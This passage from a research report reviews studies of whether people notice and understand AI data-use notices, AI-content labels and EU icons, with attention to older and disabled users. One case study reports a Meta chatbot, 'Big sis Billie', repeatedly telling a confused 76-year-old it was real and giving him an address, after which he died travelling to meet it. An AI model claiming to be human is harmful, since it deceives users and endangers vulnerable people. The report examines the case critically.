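No blind or low-vision person took part in the automated study. The 2023 study also surveyed 100 people in the UK who use assistive technology, such as magnifiers and screen readers. When Clarke and colleagues asked them to describe any problems with cookie banners, 59 said they had none. When shown a list of possible problems, 79 said they had experienced at least one, most often unclear options or a banner they could not leave. Twenty said they usually accept cookies although they would prefer to do something else. Open questions about problems with notices can therefore miss many of them.

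An AI notice could easily fail in the same way. For example, a chatbot's page might include the line "We use your chats to improve our models" in high-contrast text below the box where people type. The line would pass an automated check, but a screen reader user might type a question and press Enter without reaching it.

### A test of a chatbot's data-use notice

In *User-friendly yet rarely read*, Pearman, Young and Cranor (2022) tested a notice for a chatbot that a large US health insurer was developing to answer customers' questions about their coverage. The chatbot would send customers' data to Google Cloud, where the main US health privacy law, HIPAA, would not apply, so the insurer had to get each customer's authorization first. Customers could withdraw it later, but only for future data. They could not see or delete the data Google Cloud already held.

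The researchers compared the insurer's version with two rewrites. A readability formula rated the original authorization at grade 17, roughly graduate-student level. The first rewrite used plainer words and clear subheadings, which lowered it to grade 15. The second cut the two documents to one and put the main points in a shaded box at the top, including the sentence "Data stored by Google Cloud is not subject to HIPAA."

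In the main survey, 761 people imagined they had a painful ankle and tried to ask the chatbot what their insurance would pay for. Each person saw one of the three notices on the way. Afterward they answered questions about it, went back to read it carefully, and answered many of the same questions again.

| Share of participants who | On the first pass | After careful reading |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that Google Cloud would receive data | 39% | 79% |
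| Knew that HIPAA would not always protect the data | 21% | 59% |
| Wrongly thought Google Cloud staff could look at the data without further permission | 21% | 54% |
| Would use the chatbot | 63% | 44% |

On the first pass, the rewritten notices did no better than the original on any of these points, because most people did not read them closely enough to benefit. Once people read carefully, 73% and 65% of those with the two rewritten versions understood the point about HIPAA, compared with 39% of those with the original.

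Careful reading also led about a fifth of the participants to switch from saying they would use the chatbot to saying they would not or were unsure, and many of them gave privacy as the reason. This is the study's strongest evidence against treating a click as informed consent, because many people had at first agreed to something they would have turned down if they had understood it.

Reading again did not correct every mistake. The share of people who thought Google Cloud's employees could freely look at their data more than doubled, although the rewritten notices ruled this out. Many people probably assumed that Google's staff could see the data once they learned that Google would hold it. A company that tests a notice with only one question may therefore miss a new misunderstanding the notice has created.

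People misunderstood the word "HIPAA" in much the same way as the term "privacy policy". In interviews, several people thought the document meant that the insurer could not share their data, when its purpose was to get permission to share it. In a second survey of 456 people, 66% believed that HIPAA stops any company from sharing health data without the patient's permission. The researchers replaced the word with "federal healthcare privacy laws" in one version, but readers had the same expectation of the new phrase, and the change made no significant difference.

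In the main survey, 8.5% of participants expected a person, not a machine, to type the answers. A notice about how a chatbot uses data makes little sense to someone who believes they are writing to an insurance clerk.

Pearman and colleagues recruited online and required a computer or tablet, so their samples probably left out most people with low technical skills. Participants had to read English, and the test versions did not work for people who are blind or have low vision. A quarter of the second survey's participants were aged 63 or over, but it was designed to compare two wordings, not age groups. The study tested an AI notice directly, but its implications for deaf, older, low-literacy and non-native users are inferred. People who read slowly or with difficulty are unlikely to learn more from a quick read than these participants did, and they might also gain less from a second look.

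In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford analyzed the privacy policies of six US chatbot developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to use people's chats to train their models by default, and some kept the data indefinitely. The researchers also found that the policies often lacked essential information about the companies' practices, a problem that better literacy would not solve.

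### Private chats on a public feed

Meta's AI app, launched in April 2025, included a public feed called Discover, where users could read other people's conversations with the chatbot. Chats were private unless the user published them by pressing "Share" and then "Post", according to Quartz. City AM's *Inside the privacy risks of Meta's new AI app* reported that Meta described this as a four-step process.

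By June, Meta AI's public feed contained confessions of affairs, medical questions, legal problems and tax records. Many users seemed to think the "Share" button saved a chat privately, according to Android Authority's *Meta AI's public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025). Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* described a user who added "keep this private" to his public posts. MediaPost's *Meta AI Personal Chats Appearing In Public Search Feed* described another who asked the chatbot to delete his phone number, a request that also appeared in the feed.

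Meta replied that users were in control and that nothing appeared in the feed unless they chose to post it. This was literally true, since each person had pressed two buttons labelled in ordinary English, on a screen that also had a small disclaimer. But many of them had apparently not understood who would see the chat. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini shared a conversation only if the user created a link to it, so people had little reason to expect a public feed. The security expert Rachel Tobac also explained the mistakes by saying that people had already formed an idea of how chatbots work, and this one worked differently.

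Meta then drew attention to a warning shown at the moment of sharing: "Prompts you post are public and visible to everyone." It also told people to avoid sharing personal or sensitive information. In mid-June, Engadget reported that the warning was new and seemed to appear only the first time someone shared a chat. But MediaPost had quoted the same words from the BBC a few days earlier, so some people who posted by accident may have already seen the warning.

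The warning is short and mostly plain, but its one technical word, "prompts", names what will become public. Someone who does not know that a prompt is whatever they have typed or spoken to the chatbot may not see that the warning applies to their own question about a rash. "Everyone on the internet will be able to see this chat" would avoid the problem.

To undo their mistake, people had to open their profile, go to "Data & Privacy", then "Manage your information", and choose to make all their public prompts visible only to themselves. Understanding the notice late did not help people who could not find this menu.

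In its petition *Meta* (2025), which had more than 10,000 signatures by early July, the Mozilla Foundation reported that Meta had introduced a mandatory warning screen but kept it only briefly. The petition's demands included a visible sign when a chat is about to become public, the standard sharing menu familiar from phones, and a message to everyone who had already posted. Robert Hart reported for The Verge that the public feed had disappeared from the app by 2026. Without figures for accidental posts before and after the warning was introduced, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the warning worked.

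It is also uncertain who made the mistake most often. Justine Moore, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the feed was "almost entirely boomers" who seemed to have no idea that their chats were public. Moore was giving an impression from scrolling through the feed, without counting posts or knowing everyone's age. Even an accurate count would not show that older people are more likely to misunderstand the "Share" button. If most of the app's users were older, most accidental posts would come from older people even if every age group made the mistake at the same rate. Some of the embarrassing posts may also have been deliberate.

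### Shorter labels and better timing

Some notices have done better than the ones above. In 2010 Patrick Gage Kelley, Lorrie Faith Cranor and colleagues published a test of a "nutrition label" for privacy, a standard table modeled on food labels. The 764 participants used either a full-length policy, a layered one with a summary on top, or one of three standard formats: the table, a shorter table or a short text. People with the standard formats found information faster and more accurately, and enjoyed the task more. Someone who has learned to read one standard label can also read the next company's, which should help slow readers most.

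Other attempts to simplify notices have had mixed results. Pearman and colleagues cite a study of software licenses in which people spent longer on a paraphrased version and understood it better. They also cite an experiment by Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton in which simpler privacy policies had little or no effect on people's understanding or choices.

These results may differ because the participants had different tasks. Kelley and Cranor's team asked people to look up answers in the policy, so everyone had a reason to read it. The insurer's customers in Pearman and colleagues' survey wanted to ask about an ankle and had to get past the notice first. A good label improves understanding among people who read it, but it may not get many more people to read it.

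The timing of a privacy notice can affect how well people notice and remember it. In experiments published in 2015, Rebecca Balebako and colleagues showed people a smartphone quiz app's privacy notice in the app store, when the app started, during play or afterward, and later asked what they remembered. People recalled the notice better when it appeared during play than in the app store. Improving the app store notice helped, but people still remembered it less well than the one shown while they used the app.

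The experiment did not test whether people knew what the notice meant for them. But it does suggest that a chatbot could show the sentence about training when someone uploads a medical letter, with the opt-out button next to it, rather than on the sign-up screen. Timing may not be enough, because Meta's Discover feed warning also appeared at the right moment. Good timing gives people a reason to read the notice, but they still have to understand words like "prompt".

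## Do people understand labels and warnings about AI?

Most tests of AI labels have involved people who read well, use the internet often and answer questionnaires on a screen. If confident readers overlook or misread a label, someone who also struggles with the print or the language is unlikely to do better. The findings in this section are direct evidence about the general public, and any conclusions about deaf, older, low-literacy and non-native users are inferred from them.

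### Noticing a label

In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 40 people as they read news articles. In two of the three sessions, the articles had a notice about the use of AI at the top, either a single line or a short paragraph. The researchers told participants to read the notice first, but six of the 40 said in interviews that they had not noticed or read it in at least one session.

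The participants had a very good chance of seeing the notice. They were students, researchers and other staff at a research institute, and they rated their own knowledge of generative AI at 26 out of 30 on average. With only 40 people, the true share who miss such a notice could plausibly be from 7% to 29%. Even 7% would be a lot for people who had just been told to read it.

Labels attract attention when there is little else to look at. In the lab part of *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, 30 people looked at faces with the label "Made with AI", the label "Made by a human" or no label. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a stronger brain response to labeled faces within about a third of a second. Deliberately wrong labels produced a later response that researchers associate with re-evaluating what one sees. This suggests that participants read the labels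 and compared them with the faces. Noticing and reading a label is much harder on a phone screen full of captions, buttons and comments.

A label that stays on screen is also hard to miss. In *From AI labels to trust*, Fu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) showed people a five-minute AI-generated video. For half of them, the words "AI-Generated Content/Synthetic Video" stayed in the top left corner throughout, in white on a dark background. Of the 640 people who completed the experiment, the researchers excluded only eight for failing to identify which version they had seen. But participants had nothing to do except watch, while many people on social media scroll past a video after a few seconds.

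The marketing and policy researchers who advise regulators expect people to pay less attention to labels in everyday use. Miotto and Helberger, commenting on the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice, cited earlier research in which users overlooked warning labels on disinformation. *AI disclosure labels risk becoming digital background noise*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, adds that when wording and placement differ between platforms, users have to relearn what a label means each time, and few do.

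### When "AI-generated" is taken to mean "false"

Sandra Höltervennhoff, Jonas Ricker and colleagues (2026) studied what people conclude from AI labels. They began with focus groups, whose results Koltermann (2026) summarizes in *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*. Participants generally supported labels and expected them to help people avoid deception. They worried most that platforms would label some images wrongly or not at all.

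The researchers then ran an online experiment with 1,342 people in the United States and Europe. Participants saw posts that looked like news on social media, each with an image and a claim, and judged whether the claim was true. The posts covered all four combinations of real or AI-generated images and true or false claims. According to CASA's *AI Labels in Practice*, a summary from the Bochum research cluster, the examples came from fact-checking websites. One paired an AI-generated picture of a giant octopus on a beach with a false claim. The table shows how labeling the AI-generated images changed people's judgments.

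| Post | Effect of labeling on belief in the claim | Did this help? |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, labeled AI image | Lower | Yes |
| True claim, labeled AI image | Lower | No |
| True claim, real photo without a label | Higher | Yes |
| False claim, real photo without a label | Higher | No |

Overall, the labels made participants worse at telling true claims from false ones. Participants relied on whether a label was there, and the labels did not make them think harder about accuracy or change how confident they were in their answers.

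For example, a town council might use a picture labeled as AI-generated to illustrate a real warning that the river will flood tonight. Someone who thinks the label means the post is false may stay at home. A genuine photo of a flood from ten years ago, posted with the false claim that a neighboring town is under water, has no label, so it looks more believable.

This confusion is serious because it can lead to harm. "AI-generated" describes how someone made the image, not whether the claim next to it is true. The EU's Code of Practice states that its labels are not meant to inform people about the trustworthiness of content. The mistake about unlabeled posts is harder to correct than the mistake about labeled ones because there is no notice to reword. A platform would have to explain what a missing label means, and people would have to remember the explanation.

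The experiment measured people's judgments of claims and did not ask them what the label meant. Some participants may have understood it and guessed that posts with AI images are more often false. Whether that guess is sensible depends on the posts. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of the 100 posts in a feed have labeled AI images, and 10 of those make false claims. The other 80 have real photos, and 20 of those make false claims. Someone who believes only the unlabeled posts will reject 10 true claims and accept 20 false ones, making 30 mistakes. Someone who believes every post will also make 30. Disbelieving labeled posts leads to fewer mistakes than believing everything only if more than half of the labeled posts are false, and readers who do so will still believe the 20 false claims with real photos.

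*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how social media platforms label AI content under EU law, cites several studies in which labels reduced belief in true claims or increased belief in misleading content that had no label. It also cites studies in which labels helped to counter misinformation. Labels can have both effects because the distrust they cause lowers belief in true claims as well as false ones.

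The best sample comes from Britain. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) surveyed 3,861 adults from a panel recruited from randomly drawn addresses. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying ChatGPT had generated the report, but was otherwise identical. People who saw the label rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale. They were also less interested in learning about the policy, though no less likely to support it.

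The drop in accuracy ratings was small, about 4% of the scale, and smaller still among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Some of the distrust may come from unfamiliarity with the technology, which the explanation would reduce. But the explanation also mentioned that AI is increasingly used to produce news articles, which may have made people suspicious of the unlabeled article too. That would narrow the gap without improving anyone's understanding of the label.

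In the video experiment by Fu and colleagues, by contrast, the label made people rate the video as less authentic but had no significant direct effect on how much they trusted it or how risky they thought it was. This is closer to what a label is supposed to do. The subject may explain the difference. The video taught the Pomodoro method, a way of dividing work into timed intervals, and few people would suspect anyone of lying about that, whereas the posts in the Bochum experiment were chosen because their truth was in question.

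### Which words people connect with AI

Much of this confusion arises even though people know what the words mean. In an early study, Epstein and colleagues (2023) tested which label terms people connect with which kinds of content. Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) report in *Labeling Synthetic Content* that participants in that study associated "AI-generated" most consistently with content made using AI. The term worked poorly for misleading content, for which "Manipulated" and "Not Real" worked best.

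So when people match words to content, they can tell "made by AI" from "misleading". The Bochum participants instead had to decide whether a claim was true, often with little else to go on, and the label was the easiest clue. A company that tests its label only by asking what the words mean could get good results and still mislead people when the label appears next to a claim.

These findings also limit what a single label can do. "AI-generated" is a good choice for telling people how an image was made. To warn people about deception, a platform needs a different word, and it needs to know that the content is deceptive, not just that it came from an AI system.

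Gamage and colleagues tested ten designs for AI labels on social media, which varied in sentiment, icon and color, position, and level of detail. They randomly assigned 911 participants to see one of the designs or no label. People who saw a label were more likely to believe that the content was AI-generated, a deepfake or edited by AI. How much they trusted the label depended on its design. The labels did not significantly change whether people would like, comment on or share a post.

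This is good evidence that labels can convey the basic message, but it does not show that people understood the difference between AI creating a whole image and AI retouching part of it. According to Miotto and Helberger, participants in the study asked for more information, including where an image came from, which software produced it and which parts AI altered.

### How much of it did AI make?

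People often assume that AI made the whole thing, as Helberger and colleagues described, and this can also make them doubt what they read. Prajod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, in which labeling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate, whether they were true or false. Altay and Gilardi attributed this to readers assuming that no human had been involved. Assuming that AI did everything is different from confusing "AI-made" with "false", but each mistake can reinforce the other, because readers have more reason to doubt an article that nobody checked than one that a journalist wrote and AI proofread.

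Longer notices can correct the assumption, but people may not read them. In the eye-tracking study, one participant read a one-line notice that an AI tool had been used to "add an extra layer to the editing process" and said of their mother, "I don't know what she would understand from that." People who read one-line notices looked at the page for about a fifth longer than those who read detailed ones, and their eyes moved around it more. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a short notice leaves readers with a question, so they search the article for clues. This explanation is tentative because the two kinds of notice went to different groups and only 30 people provided usable eye-tracking data.

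Of the 34 people in the final analysis, 22 preferred the detailed notices, but six said these were too long and that readers would probably skip them, as they do with cookie banners. Fifteen suggested a short notice that readers could expand. This would suit confident readers, but someone who does not understand the short version may not realize that the rest is worth opening.

Graphics are another option. Kusters and colleagues tested four ways of showing how journalists and AI had shared the work on an article: a text, two kinds of timeline, and a menu-based chatbot. In a lab study with 32 people, text was the least effective. The timelines gave a clearer overview, but the one organized by who did the work made AI's part seem larger in articles written mostly by people. The one organized by task made the human part seem larger in articles written mostly by AI. Graphics might help people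 who find text difficult, but publishers would have to check whether the graphics also mislead them.

### The EU icons

In June 2026, the European Commission published three free icons for labeling deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. All three are based on the capital letters "AI". The table summarizes the guidance in the Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content*.

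| Icon | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" (basic icon) | AI was involved, or the publisher adds its own explanation | A deepfake video with the words "voices generated with" before the icon |
| "AI" with "generated" | AI made all of the content | A fully AI-generated video of a politician |
| "AI" with "modified" | AI changed something that a person had made | A photo in which AI has swapped someone's face |

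Companies that have to label content can use a mark other than the EU icons, and using an EU icon does not prove that they comply with the AI Act.

The Commission tested various designs on users before choosing these. According to the annex to the Code of Practice, the tests took place in several EU countries and covered whether people noticed, recognized and understood the icons, and how the icons affected trust and perceptions of authenticity. All the designs were easy to notice. Versions with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity, and respondents indicated that the text made the nature of the content less ambiguous. The Commission makes a broader claim on its web page, where it reports that adding text to the basic icon improved performance "across all measures".

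This result is plausible, because viewers could take "AI" alone in the corner of a video to be the video's topic or a button that opens an AI tool. But neither the annex nor the web page reports how many people took part, in which countries and languages, or whether they included older people, disabled people or people with low literacy. The Code says the findings and methodology will be made public, but the full report does not appear to have been published by early December 2026.

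Without the report, we can't tell how well people understood even the best version. Better performance could mean an increase from 30% to 45% or from 80% to 95%, but only the second would make the icon a reliable notice. We also don't know whether the Commission tested comprehension, for example by asking people to explain the icon, or relied on people's own views of how clear it was. The comment about ambiguity sounds more like an opinion than a test result.

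Companies that sign the Code only have to use the letters "AI". The Code encourages them to add "generated" or "modified" but does not require it, so they can choose the version that did worse in the Commission's own test. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, cited in PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026), "generated" could suggest that a work has no human author, which might weaken its copyright protection. Companies may therefore choose their wording for legal reasons unrelated to what viewers understand.

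The Code requires signatories to consider their audience when they design labels, including differences in AI literacy and language proficiency and the needs of older people. This gives signatories a strong reason to include the word. They might also need to test whether people recognize "AI" at all, since the letters normally stay in English even where the local abbreviation is different.

Even when a label says "modified," viewers may not know what AI changed. Under the Commission's guidance, the same icon could appear on a photo with a politician's face swapped in and on a photo of an empty apartment that AI has furnished. The face swap might change someone's vote, while the added furniture matters mainly to people looking for a home. The Code encourages companies to explain the change in a second layer, such as text that opens when someone taps the icon, but viewers who don't tap won't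 see the explanation.

### "AI can make mistakes"

There is much less evidence on notices about AI's limits than on AI labels. The research on labels suggests that many people will overlook these notices, since chatbot users, unlike the participants in the eye-tracking study, are not told to read the line under the chat.

The notice "AI can make mistakes" is easy to read and would score well on a readability formula, but users need to know more than what the words mean. They need to know what kind of mistakes it refers to. Someone might think of spelling errors or an outdated phone number, but not of invented citations. They also need to know that a wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one, so they can't rely on noticing when something is off. And they need to know that checking is up to them, and how to do it.

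The 2025 and 2026 studies described earlier didn't measure whether people understood the notices themselves. Zhou and colleagues tested general knowledge of AI, and Kelley and colleagues asked which phrases people liked. The respondent who wanted to know how companies expected people to double-check had apparently understood the warning but not what to do about it.

Most people in that survey already believed that generative AI makes mistakes, so a study of notices about AI's limits should look separately at people who don't believe this. An average for all users would mostly reflect what people knew before seeing the notice.

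If people take a missing AI label as a sign that a post is true, they might also take a missing warning about a chatbot's limits as a sign that its answer is safe. This could happen when a chatbot adds a warning to only some medical answers. It is only a hypothesis, but researchers could test it with the same design as the Bochum experiment, by showing people correct and incorrect answers with and without a warning.

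### Who took part

The table shows what is known about the participants in five of these studies.

| Study | Participants | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Prajod and colleagues | 40, of whom 34 were analyzed | People on one research campus; two of the 34 were 65 or older |
| *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, online part | 178 | Users of the online platform Prolific; 2.9% were 65 or older, and almost all took the survey in English |
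| Höltervennhoff and colleagues, main experiment | 1,342 | People in the United States and Europe who answered an online survey |
| Fu and colleagues | 640, of whom 617 were analyzed | Users of an online research platform |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 | People aged 16 or over from randomly drawn addresses in Great Britain, resident there for at least five years |

Online studies filter out many of the people missing from this evidence. Participants have to find the study, read a consent form and follow written instructions before they see the label. Someone with low literacy is likely to give up first. Someone who reads slowly in a second language may take part but fail an attention check. The papers by Prajod and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues, and the study of faces, all describe their background questions, and none of those questions covers hearing or sign language. Deaf people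 may have taken part, but nobody could tell from the data how they did.

The British study comes closest to representing the whole population. Its sample should include many older people, because it started from random addresses, but its main results are averages for the public as a whole. Its five-year residence rule excludes recent immigrants, who are among the most likely to struggle with a notice in English. Wang and colleagues also found that 53% of respondents in mid-2024 had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. That figure has probably fallen since then, but campus samples and online panels can still make the public look much better informed than it is.

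Some researchers also exclude participants who miss a notice. Prajod and colleagues excluded the six who had missed one, and Fu and colleagues excluded the eight who could not identify the version they had seen. This makes sense for measuring how a notice affects people who read it, but the excluded participants are among the most important for finding out whether a notice works.

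## Do AI notices work for older adults?

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit a woman he had met on Facebook Messenger, who was actually "Big sis Billie", a chatbot created by Meta. He had never fully regained his mental focus after a stroke in 2017, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and his wife had booked a dementia screening. On his way to the visit, he fell while hurrying to catch a train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed the case for Reuters, partly from the chat transcript, which Wongbandue's family shared.

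The chat had a notice at the top: "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." The chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in smaller type under the chatbot's name, but the profile picture had a blue check mark next to it, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. When Wongbandue repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, the chatbot replied "I'm REAL", then gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

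### Where the notice failed

Nobody knows whether Wongbandue read the notice. If he did, he had to remember it, because it was no longer on the screen when the chatbot suggested meeting.

He may also have misunderstood the notice, which describes the messages but not the sender. A reader could think that a real woman was using AI to write her texts. The European Commission's model wording, "You are interacting with an AI system", makes that mistake less likely.

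People who understand and remember a notice must also believe it, and here both the check mark and the chatbot's replies contradicted it. Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages, and found no restriction on bots telling users they were real people. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Billie and other Meta characters were still telling a Reuters reporter that they were real.

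Wongbandue asked the chatbot whether it was real, as a careful person should. His daughter, Julie, believes he would probably not have expected to find anyone in New York if it had not claimed to be real.

This case is an example of how a notice can fail, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens. It became public because Wongbandue died and his family had the transcript. Someone who read the same notice and closed the chat would not have made the news. Wongbandue's illness also makes him a poor guide to most people his age.

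Linda's reaction may be more typical. When Julie looked at the messages and told her mother that Billie was an AI, Linda replied, "It's a what?" She may have been in shock, but she may also not have known the term. Linda, a retired hospital worker, had suspected a scam from the start, so she probably had trouble because she was unfamiliar with AI, not because she had poor judgment.

### What changes with age

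Most people find small print harder to read from their forties onward, and older eyes need more contrast. Larger text helps, but at twice the text size a phone screen holds about a quarter as many words, so a notice at the top of a chat scrolls out of sight sooner. Many older people also lose some hearing, which makes spoken notices harder to follow.

Working memory (the ability to keep something in mind while doing something else) and the ability to divide attention tend to decline gradually with age. These declines make it harder to take in a notice that appears at the same time as the chatbot's first message. This is a reason to show the notice before the conversation starts and keep it visible afterward.

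Unfamiliarity with interface conventions is a separate problem, because it depends on experience and not on the aging brain. Someone who has never used an app with expandable labels may not know that tapping "AI Info" opens an explanation. Partial familiarity can also mislead people. Someone who has learned that a blue check mark means a genuine account may assume that a chatbot's account with a check mark belongs to a person.

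Vocabulary and general knowledge hold up well in healthy aging, and long experience of advertising and fraud can help older adults. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, tested people's judgment online for its *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025*. The table combines those results with age breakdowns from Ofcom's *Top trends from our latest look at the UK's media lives*.

| Task | Younger adults | Over-65s |
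|---|---|---|
| Recognize sponsored links in search results | 37% (ages 16–24) | 59% |
| Respond safely to a mock scam email | 70% (ages 25–34) | 92% |
| Recognize a fake social media profile | 86% (ages 16–24) | 73% |

None of these tasks involved an AI notice, so they are only indirect evidence. The sponsored-link task is the closest, because people had to recognize paid content, and older adults did much better at it. They did worse with fake profiles, which a chatbot like Billie most resembles. Even there, performance did not decline steadily with age, since people aged 45 to 54 scored 70%. The over-65s in these figures all use the internet, and older people who don't might do worse.

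Most people over 65 do not have dementia, a decline in memory and thinking severe enough to interfere with everyday life, so it would be a mistake to design notices as if everyone that age were impaired. A healthy 80-year-old may need larger text and more time but can learn that a chatbot is a machine and remember it the next day. Someone with dementia may understand the notice and forget it within minutes, or be unable to weigh it against a persuasive reply. Better wording will help that person less than a chatbot that never claims to be human, or a relative who can see what is happening. Averaging the two groups in a study could easily lead to the wrong advice for both.

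Factors other than age can also make people vulnerable. Robert Mahari, a Stanford researcher quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), suggested that anyone who is lonely could be at risk from AI companions.

### What older adults know about AI

Older adults use AI much less than younger ones. According to the Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025*, 59% of people aged 18 to 24 had used generative AI in the past week, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over. ChatGPT accounted for most of the gap. Use of Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot differed little by age, probably because companies build them into products that people of all ages already use.

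Some older people will therefore come across a chatbot without looking for one. Wongbandue's first message to Billie was the letter "T", apparently a typing error, and the chat then appeared in the same inbox as his conversations with family and friends. The notice may be the only clue that a chatbot in Messenger is AI, whereas someone who downloads ChatGPT already knows.

Cerino, Felts and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,008 US adults for *Older Adults' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence as a Source of Advice*. Among those aged 60 and over, 74% were at least a little familiar with AI, but only 28% had used it. About a third did not trust AI tools at all to give good advice, and average trust fell with age. This caution could protect older people, but only when they realize they are dealing with AI.

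Older adults may recognize the term "AI" without knowing what it means. For *What should AI explain to you?* (2026), van Leersum interviewed 28 people aged 66 to 86 in the Netherlands in the summer of 2024. All of them had heard of AI but struggled to define it. Almost all mentioned the idea of a machine at least as smart as a human. Van Leersum did not interview younger people, who might have struggled too.

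Those who had tried companies' chatbots disliked them. One described typing a question and being asked to rephrase it. People who know only chatbots like that have little reason to suspect that something fluent and affectionate is a chatbot. An interaction notice for this audience should probably explain the term, for example with "This is a computer program, not a person."

### Tests of AI notices with older people

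The most direct test so far took place in China. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed 200 people aged 60 and over screenshots of a chatbot answering two questions, one about a service or travel decision and one about sleep and tiredness. For half of the participants, a notice under the answers warned that the answer might be incomplete or might not suit their circumstances, and recommended checking authoritative sources. Labels such as "authoritative source A" appeared above the notice.

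| Result | Without the notice and labels | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Reported seeing a prompt about sources | 15% | 75% |
| Correct answers out of 8 | 6.32 | 6.33 |
| Intention to check the answer, out of 7 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Willingness to rely on the answer, out of 7 | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Opened optional source information | 27% | 42% |

Some participants reported a prompt that was not there, so the 75% is probably a little too high. If people who missed the real prompt guessed "yes" at the same rate, about 70% actually noticed it. That is a good result for a small label, but the conditions were favorable because the text was large with strong contrast and nothing on the screen moved.

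The notice made people somewhat more inclined to check, by about the same amount whatever their digital skills. The difference in how many opened the source information could be due to chance. Most of the comprehension questions were about the chatbot's answer, and only some were about its caveats. The score therefore shows that the notice did not hinder comprehension, but not how many people understood the notice.

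A third of the participants had help from a relative or interviewer, who could read the screen aloud word for word. Allowing help brought in people most studies miss, but it may also have made the notice harder to overlook. Among the 134 who took part alone, the effect on checking was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

The source labels did not refer to any real source. The researchers kept them generic to avoid implying that anyone had verified the answer, but "authoritative source A" could easily give that impression. The chatbot's answers were also cautious and free of deliberate errors, so the experiment could not show whether the notice helps people catch a wrong answer.

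The evidence on AI labels is weaker. Zhang (2026), in *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers*, studied how older people in China respond to health videos with AI-generated presenters. In a survey of 101 people aged 60 and over, participants rated their confidence in telling AI presenters from real doctors at about 4 out of 5 on average, and gave themselves a similar score for noticing the platform's warning that a video may be AI-generated.

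Before the survey, Zhang showed videos with real and AI-generated presenters to 12 people from a center for older adults. Most said afterward that they had found it hard to tell immediately which presenters were real. Zhang concludes that older adults have high confidence but low ability. The confidence is well documented for this group, but the evidence for low ability comes from interviews, because Zhang did not score how many presenters each person identified correctly. The study had no younger comparison group, and everyone in it had already watched AI-generated health videos.

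Some participants used the platform's warnings to adjust their judgment. If that is common, a missing or unreadable label would matter a great deal to people who cannot rely on what they see. But overconfident viewers may not look for a label, so one that appears only after a tap on an icon would work poorly for this audience.

### Comparing older and younger people

No published experiment appears to compare how well different age groups notice or understand AI notices. In recent studies of related questions, age differences are smaller and less consistent than stereotypes about older adults suggest.

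In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) had 1,485 US adults aged 18 to 77 put ready-made questions to a simulated chatbot and rate how human it seemed. Adults aged 18 to 26 gave it the lowest ratings, about one point below average on a 25-point scale. Those aged 58 to 77 rated it half a point above average, almost exactly the same as people aged 27 to 42.

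Hearing the answers read aloud made the system seem slightly more human to every age group. Voice assistants may therefore need clearer notices than text chatbots for users of all ages. However, none of the participants saw an AI notice, and people can rate a system as humanlike without believing it is a person.

Studies differ on whether older people are worse at spotting AI content. Cohn and colleagues cite research on German speakers aged 18 to 64 in which older participants were worse at detecting AI-generated audio, but age made no significant difference for images or text. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, accuracy fell with each older age group. Older participants put more weight on authenticity and often assumed that a polished advertisement was human work. That assumption was reasonable for most of their lives, and a visible label could correct it.

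Older people may respond more strongly to a label when they do take it in. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some nothing about the author. About 95% of those with the AI label believed it, but overall the label did not change how persuasive the argument was.

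Older participants were the exception, reacting more negatively to the argument when it had the AI label than when it had the human one. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the participants came from an online research platform where people are used to AI. Still, the result does not fit well with the idea that older people simply overlook labels. It is unclear whether the reaction helped them, because the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the arguments.

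### Larger text, lasting labels and honest answers

Larger text is easy to provide and removes an obvious obstacle, but the Chinese experiment suggests that it is not enough, since about a quarter of participants did not report seeing a prompt in large, clear type. A notice should also stay in place when someone enlarges the text or scrolls through the messages.

A persistent label solves the memory problem because people can look at it whenever they have doubts. The video experiment by Fu and colleagues showed that nearly everyone can identify a label that stays on screen, although the participants were not specifically older adults. Billie's chat also displayed "AI" under the name, but this did not help Wongbandue. A stronger version would put "computer program, not a person" next to the name, in the same size type, and leave out the check mark. Users may stop noticing even this label after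 a while, but they can still check it when they have a reason to.

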